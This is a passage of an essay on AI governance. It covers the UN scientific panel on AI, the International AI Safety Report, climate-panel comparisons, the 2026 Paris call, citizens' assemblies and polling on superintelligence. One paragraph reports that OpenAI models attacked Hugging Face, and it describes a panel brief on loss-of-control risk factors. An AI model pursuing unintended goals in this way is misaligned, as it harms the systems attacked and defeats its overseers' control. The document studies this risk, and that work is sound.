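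The panel's work has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel can report that junior hiring has fallen in certain occupations, but it cannot recommend that governments tax AI to pay for retraining. At the launch of the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and weaken its ability to provide evidence.

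This is a good rule, but the panel doesn't always follow it. The report states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, but whether they are needed depends on how much delay or expense people would accept for safety. It also calls a UN platform a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk, which may be true but is advice from a UN body.

### What the panel could not establish

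The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- the management and governance of AI.

The panel's report is much closer in scope to a societal assessment than anything the safety regulators examine. Some of its most useful pages list what researchers don't yet know.

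The panel can't say with confidence whether time savings on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy. Forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how much new work will appear. Studies also measure time saved on existing tasks, such as drafting a contract, better than they measure the value of new products and services, some of which haven't been invented yet.

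The report's estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output. This range overstates how much economists disagree, because the highest figure comes from a scenario in which machines eventually do everything, while the lowest is a forecast for the next decade.

The panel explains weak productivity statistics partly by the "productivity J-curve". Suppose an insurance office with ten claims handlers assigns two of them to spend a year cleaning up records and rewriting procedures for an AI system. If the office settles 20% fewer claims with the same payroll, its measured productivity falls by 20%, even though the two are building something valuable. Once the system works, the ten might settle 50% more claims than they did originally, so a graph of productivity would dip and then rise like the letter J. As the panel points out, poor figures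 today could therefore come before large gains, but the figures would look just as poor if the AI system never made up for the lost work.

The panel also could not reach a clear conclusion about what form the effects on jobs will take. Economies have created plenty of new work in the past, but the new jobs were not always good or open to everyone. People at the start of their careers may be the most exposed. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal employment, so the panel warns that policies based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It advises caution when companies attribute layoffs to AI, because they often exaggerate what their AI can do.

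The gaps extend beyond economics. Researchers have snapshots of how people use chatbots but understand little about how millions of conversations together change trust, politics or social life. The panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, but little evidence about which ones work, so a government that accepted all its findings would still have to guess which to use.

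### How 40 people agree

The panel first met in March and finished its report within three months, after one meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. This is extremely fast for an international body, and it led to some mistakes. In one place the report states that forecasters expect AI to contribute 1.2% a year to American productivity growth, but a footnote gives the same 1.2% as productivity growth from all causes, which is a much weaker claim about AI.

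The panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. She also described it as the minimum that all the members agreed on. Under the report's disclaimer, however, members broadly agree with the findings but don't have to endorse every point.

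Consensus makes it harder for critics to dismiss the report as the work of a few alarmed scientists, but it also keeps readers from seeing how far the members disagree. Suppose half the members expected AI to reduce the hiring of trainee lawyers by 5% over ten years, and the other half expected 50%. All 40 could sign a sentence saying that hiring "may fall". A law school planning its intake would learn much more from the two numbers. The panel could publish each member's estimates without names, as forecasting surveys do. The resolution's mandate doesn't prevent this, since the panel describes its task as documenting disagreements as well as consensus.

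The panel also has to leave out military AI, because the General Assembly limited it to the non-military domain. It can study how a government might use AI to watch its citizens, but not how automated weapons might let a ruler do without soldiers, or how conflicts between armed forces might escalate. These are some of the most serious possible effects on political power, so a report that covers "human rights, information and democracy" but omits them could easily leave readers too reassured.

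Thematic briefs let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI respond to events between annual reports. It published the first on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), lists three conditions that had combined: a goal the developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a reason for reassurance. The AAAI panel of 2009 was much more willing to reassure the public.

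The panel would find it harder to cover jobs this quickly. The attack left computer records, and METR and Redwood had already investigated it, but nobody has a comparable record of the trainees law firms decided not to hire. The panel lists the environment, child safety, courts and financial markets as possible topics for future briefs. Employment is not on the list, though the panel says the list is incomplete. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

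### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

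This report is narrower than the UN panel's. It concentrates on the most capable general-purpose AI, the risks emerging from it and ways to manage them. Six of the eight risks it examines involve misuse or malfunction, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The other two are effects on labour markets and risks to human autonomy.

It finds no sign that AI has affected total employment, but some early signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. It adds that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those lost. The UN panel reaches similar conclusions but examines in more detail who will own AI, what happens to governments that tax wages, and how poorer countries might fare.

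The safety report is stronger on autonomy, which it defines as people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It discusses evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its answers without checking them. It also covers the small share of companion-app users who show signs of growing loneliness. The UN panel's domain on culture and autonomy deals mostly with neglected languages, children and companion chatbots. Neither report has much on how people would live if their work were no longer needed.

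Agreement between the two reports provides less confirmation than readers might expect, because they share a chair and the UN panel cites the safety report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma. Two groups that read the same studies can also make the same mistake. The safety report's organisers issued two short updates in October and November 2025 because they thought a year between editions was too long.

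### The comparison with climate science

People often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for the climate panel, which does no research of its own, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers.

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | Climate panel |
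|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts | Hundreds of scientists for each assessment |
| What does it cover? | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Climate change, its effects and responses |
| What do governments do? | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Approve the summary line by line |
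| How often does it appear? | Yearly, with extra briefs | About yearly, with occasional updates | Every five to seven years, with special reports between |

In line-by-line approval, delegates from all member governments go through the summary sentence by sentence until nobody objects. A government that has accepted every sentence can't easily claim later that the science is foreign propaganda. But any government can also hold out against a sentence it dislikes. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts from the summary that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. The charts stayed in the longer report, which fewer politicians read.

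The AI panel's members control their own text, so governments can't delete findings from it, but governments also have less of a stake in it. American officials who voted against the panel's membership have never had to accept any of its findings. Line-by-line approval would give the findings more weight in Washington and Beijing only if both governments took part. The two countries, which have most of the world's computing power, could then delete whatever embarrassed their companies.

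The climate panel's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. An AI panel on the same schedule would have started two years before researchers invented the transformer and finished a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

Climate scientists can work slowly because their basic theory is settled. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet. In 1979, American scientists estimated that doubling the amount in the air would eventually raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. The range narrowed over those 42 years, but the first estimate was roughly right. No comparable theory lets researchers predict AI's effects on society, such as how many trainees a law firm will hire, from the computing power used to train a model.

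Climate and AI assessments differ less when they cover effects on society. In 2022 the climate panel decided that it could not give a reliable range for the total economic damage from warming, because the estimates varied too much and were too hard to compare. The panel could use physics to estimate how hot the world might get, but the damage also depends on what people build, grow and move. AI assessors have the same difficulty, and they have no equivalent physics to work from.

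The AI panel could still copy the climate panel's way of expressing uncertainty. The climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The AI panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is as hard to check as the AAAI panel's "low likelihood".

### Proposals for more powerful bodies

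The panel has no right to test a model or demand a developer's records. In 2023, Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a stronger arrangement, an international consortium for evaluating societal-scale risks from advanced AI. Developers and outside evaluators would belong to it. The consortium would divide the work so that evaluators didn't all test for the same dangers, and would help coordinate the response when they found something alarming.

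A consortium could make better use of scarce experts and give smaller countries test results they could not produce themselves. But developers would be both members of the consortium and subjects of its tests, so it would need rules to stop them from choosing their own examiners. "Societal-scale" refers to the size of the possible harm, so the tests would mostly measure dangerous abilities rather than effects on jobs.

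In 2025 an expert group convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly and chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn asked the assembly to hold a special session on AGI. The group wanted governments to consider a global observatory to give early warning of AGI, a system for certifying safe models, a framework treaty, and a possible UN agency. A session could make many governments take the subject seriously for the first time, but it would not examine anything itself. New UN bodies also take time to produce results. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the present scientific panel, and its first report appeared 21 months later.

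Access is a serious obstacle for any international evaluator. Developers worry about leaks, and governments increasingly treat the best models as matters of national security. Most members of an international inspection team would be foreign nationals, so an order like the American ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 would stop them from testing the model.

An evaluator with the power to impose binding rules would need the consent of the United States and China. The General Assembly can recommend rules for AI but can't impose them on developers. The Security Council can bind states, but either country can veto its decisions, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it.

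Supporters of an AI inspectorate often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. But under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. Under comparable rules for AI, inspectors would check nearly every country except the two that build almost all the leading models.

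Governments have consented to intrusive inspection before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. Each side accepted this because it got to inspect its rival in return. Missiles are easier to count than copies of a model, but the same bargain might appeal to two governments that each fear the other's AI. They would have little reason to include unemployment in it, since knowing how many jobs the other had lost wouldn't make either more secure.

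### The Paris call of November 2026

Some governments and companies have instead made voluntary promises. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, many of them by video, and some signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they promised:

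- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. Evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control.
- They will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format, in a shared public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
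- Developers will disclose known abilities, limits and risks, admit qualified independent experts, and build ways to shut their systems down.
- Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the original signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four other organisations.

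BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose countries were not among the first signatories. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that no official representative of the European Union was on the list of participants, although the EU has the strongest powers over frontier models. Others can still sign the call.

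It is separate from an earlier declaration made in the same city. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) describes a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI that 58 countries signed in February 2025. China signed that one, but the United States and Britain did not.

The French government's announcement of the 2026 call included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, so even governments that favour cooperation may not want identical rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit independent evaluators, so the common format and shared repository would probably add most for them. If both companies published their results in the same form, a small country could compare their models without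 testing either. But the agreed priorities are weapons, hacking and loss of control, so a labour ministry would find little in the repository to help it plan for fewer jobs.

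## Who should decide which consequences are acceptable?

Suppose a perfect assessment showed that a new AI system would raise a country's output by 10% and end the occupation of 5% of its workers, mostly translators. Anna and Ben both believe these figures. If wages make up 60% of output and the translators earn the average, their lost wages come to 3% of output, so the country could replace those wages with less than a third of the gain. Anna would therefore release the system. Ben wouldn't, because nobody has promised to pay the translators, and he thinks money can't fully make up for losing work they trained for years to do. Anna answers that delay also harms people, such as patients whose hospital could have used the extra money.

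A better forecast might narrow some disagreements like this, for example by showing how many translators would find other jobs. But Anna and Ben already agree about what will happen. They disagree about how much loss a few people should bear so that many can gain, and someone has to decide between them.

### Developers, experts, governments or the public?

At present the developer usually decides. It knows its product best, and it may have to pay damages if the product hurts someone. Dean Ball, who helped write the American government's AI plan, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast debate *Superintelligence* that he suspects no leading developer would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. But liability doesn't protect the translators, because courts don't generally award damages to people who lose business to a cheaper product. The developer would collect part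 of the 10% and owe them nothing. A big enough disaster could also cost more than any company can pay.

Experts can judge better than most people whether a safeguard works. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued in the same debate that independent scientists should weigh a system's harms against its benefits before approving it, as they do for drugs. But in Anna and Ben's case, the scientists would have nothing left to calculate, and they couldn't determine from their training how many careers a 10% gain is worth. Critics of the 1975 Asilomar meeting made a similar complaint about biologists.

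Voters can remove an elected government if they dislike its choices, which is why the Commons business committee wants ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, to set the acceptable level of risk. A government can also tax the winners and pay the translators, which would answer one of Ben's objections. But voters in an election have to judge AI along with every other issue, and *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a collapse of American trust in both the federal government and technology executives. Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that democratic governments are supposed to react to what the public wants. That works for gradual harms, but it is too late once a harm is irreversible.

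The case for letting the public decide directly is that people should consent to what will happen to them. A majority vote doesn't guarantee everyone's consent, because the 95% who would keep their occupations could vote to take the gain and leave the translators with nothing. Requiring everyone's agreement would protect the translators, but it would also let any one person block almost any technology. Most people also have no time to study the evidence, a problem that organised public deliberation tries to solve.

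### The Danish consensus conference

In the United States, panels of medical experts began meeting in 1977 to agree on what was known about particular treatments. According to Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, the Danish Board of Technology adapted this model in the late 1980s. It put ordinary citizens on the panel and had the experts answer their questions. *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia article, a chapter by Perko (2025) and the database Participedia describe the main steps:

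1. Members of parliament ask for a conference several months before they have to deal with a technical issue.
2. The board appoints a committee of experts and interested parties to oversee the process, and prepares background material.
3. It recruits 12 to 16 citizens and covers their costs.
4. The citizens study the subject over two weekends and choose their questions.
5. At a four-day public conference, they hear and question the experts, then write their conclusions together.
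6. On the last morning they read the document aloud to the experts, the audience and journalists.

The panel must decide by consensus rather than by majority vote. This protects a member who would lose from a technology, but it may encourage wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, parliament declined to fund research on genetically modified animals under its new biotechnology programme. By mid-1999 a dozen countries had held about 30 such panels, 18 of them run by the Danish board, according to Health Canada. The board depended on a government grant, which the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology* puts at about 13 million kroner a year, and became a private foundation in 2012 after losing that support. Like the American Office of Technology Assessment, it had advised politicians who could withdraw its funding.

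### Forty citizens in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly is usually larger than a consensus conference and selects its members by lottery. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held one on AI in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political views.

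The weighting corrected some imbalances. For example, people with university-level education made up 49% of the volunteers but 38% of the assembly. The weighting could not correct for the nine in ten people who never replied to the letter, who may see AI differently.

The members spent two weekends questioning experts and politicians, choosing five issues and writing 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people would keep meeting in person, and they wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI. They chose work as one of their five issues, although unemployment had received only 9% of the answers to the earlier questionnaire's question about priorities for AI policy. Discussion may have changed people's priorities,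 but the two groups also had different tasks.

EPFL was not an ideal host. Marcel Salathé, co-director of its AI centre, gave the introductory talk, and the members left with a more favourable view of AI. One proposal is for lasting research funding, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who have heard only one briefing can't easily tell what it left out.

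The assembly's proposals are not binding, and because it discussed AI in general, its members never had to choose between a 10% gain and protecting the translators. In EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé hopes to extend the process to the rest of Switzerland.

Other assemblies have had a clearer audience. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a randomly selected assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, gave the county council guidelines for local government's use of AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain establish a permanent assembly.

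Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would give citizens some decision-making power. After three months of training, 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Developers would have to adopt one to win certain federal contracts. This could influence how models behave, but it would not prevent a model with excellent values from replacing translators.

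### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the system under control, and the public must strongly support it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

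The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Near-human AI falls well short of that, so a developer could release the system that replaces the translators without meeting either condition.

The statement doesn't say how to measure "broad" scientific consensus. Suppose a panel of 40 scientists voted on it. If "broad" meant 90%, any five members could veto development. If a simple majority were enough, development could go ahead while 19 members expected a disaster. Either way, whoever appointed the panel would greatly influence the result. The scientists might also agree that the chance of losing control was 1% and still disagree about whether that counted as safe. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence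 safe. He thinks the aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but someone would still have to decide what level is acceptable.

Public support is no easier to define. A government could use a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the three might give different answers. If it required 60% support in a referendum, just over 40% of voters could block development. The government would also have to decide whether one vote was enough or whether people could withdraw their consent as they learned more.

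Ball objects that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that a broad definition would outlaw useful systems. He expects that by about 2030 AI will write better code and reason better about law than any person, without the dangers Tegmark fears. He also thinks researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an authorised group could do that, and that group might gain a dangerous monopoly.

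Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence, because it could list unacceptable harms and require developers to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators set standards for parts such as turbines instead of asking for proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark's version handles the definition problem fairly well, but it gives the public a much smaller role, because independent experts would decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

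Other supporters defend the statement as a declaration of values. Tegmark pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought a child labour ban was far easier to put into practice. I think the comparison justifies signing a statement without a finished policy, but a law would still have to specify who decides when the conditions are met.

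### What the polls asked

Shortly before publishing the statement, the Future of Life Institute had a polling firm survey 2,000 American adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports that 64% opposed developing "Superhuman AI" under current conditions. These opponents include the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it, so nearly half of the opponents would keep the ban even if both of the statement's conditions were met.

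According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark said in the debate that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes people who were unsure and about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes.

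The survey also asked about "Expert-level AI", which it described as autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". This is close to near-human AI, and 57% wanted it either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe. Before giving their views, respondents read short descriptions of both kinds of AI, including a statement that many researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. This may have made some people more cautious.

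On a slide headed "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI", international scientific organisations ranked first, ahead of national regulators, independent scientific organisations and technology companies. People who knew least about what AI can do ranked technology companies first.

More recent polls also show concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of adults say AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten think it is "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% of those polled called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Someone's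 use of AI is therefore poor evidence that they accept its effects on everyone else.

Support for particular policies is harder to interpret. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while 25% opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI down but also think their country must develop it faster than China. A minister could struggle to satisfy both wishes. People who say AI is moving too fast also haven't said how much income they would give up to slow it down.

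### People without a vote

These polls covered only Americans, but much of the impact will be elsewhere. More than 1.5 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, many of them for American companies. Filipinos would have no vote on whether an American developer released a model that could do this work. Their government couldn't protect them by banning the model at home, because the companies that pay for the calls could use it in the United States.

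The Collective Intelligence Project has asked people around the world about AI, but one recent round had only 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. More than a third agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international talks on governing AI.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of developers and governments. They think the United States and China might both prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but neither will slow down without assurance that the other is too. Evaluators hired by developers and using the developers' own risk limits can't give a rival government that assurance. An assembly might be more credible, though it would still need technical experts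 to check what was happening. Assurance won't help if either government would rather win the race than share a slowdown.

In an assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population, Americans would have about 40 seats and Chinese people about 170. The United States, with its large lead in computing power, would have little reason to accept the result. The members might also disagree with each other. Someone from a country with few doctors might want a capable medical AI released quickly, even if the model behind it also threatened jobs in the Philippines.

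Countries could at least hear from the foreigners their decisions affect. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a project that could seriously damage a neighbour's environment, such as a nuclear power station near the border, must notify that neighbour and let its public comment. The neighbour cannot veto the project. A similar rule for AI would let the Philippines present evidence about its call centres before a system is released. The United States signed the Espoo Convention but has never ratified it.
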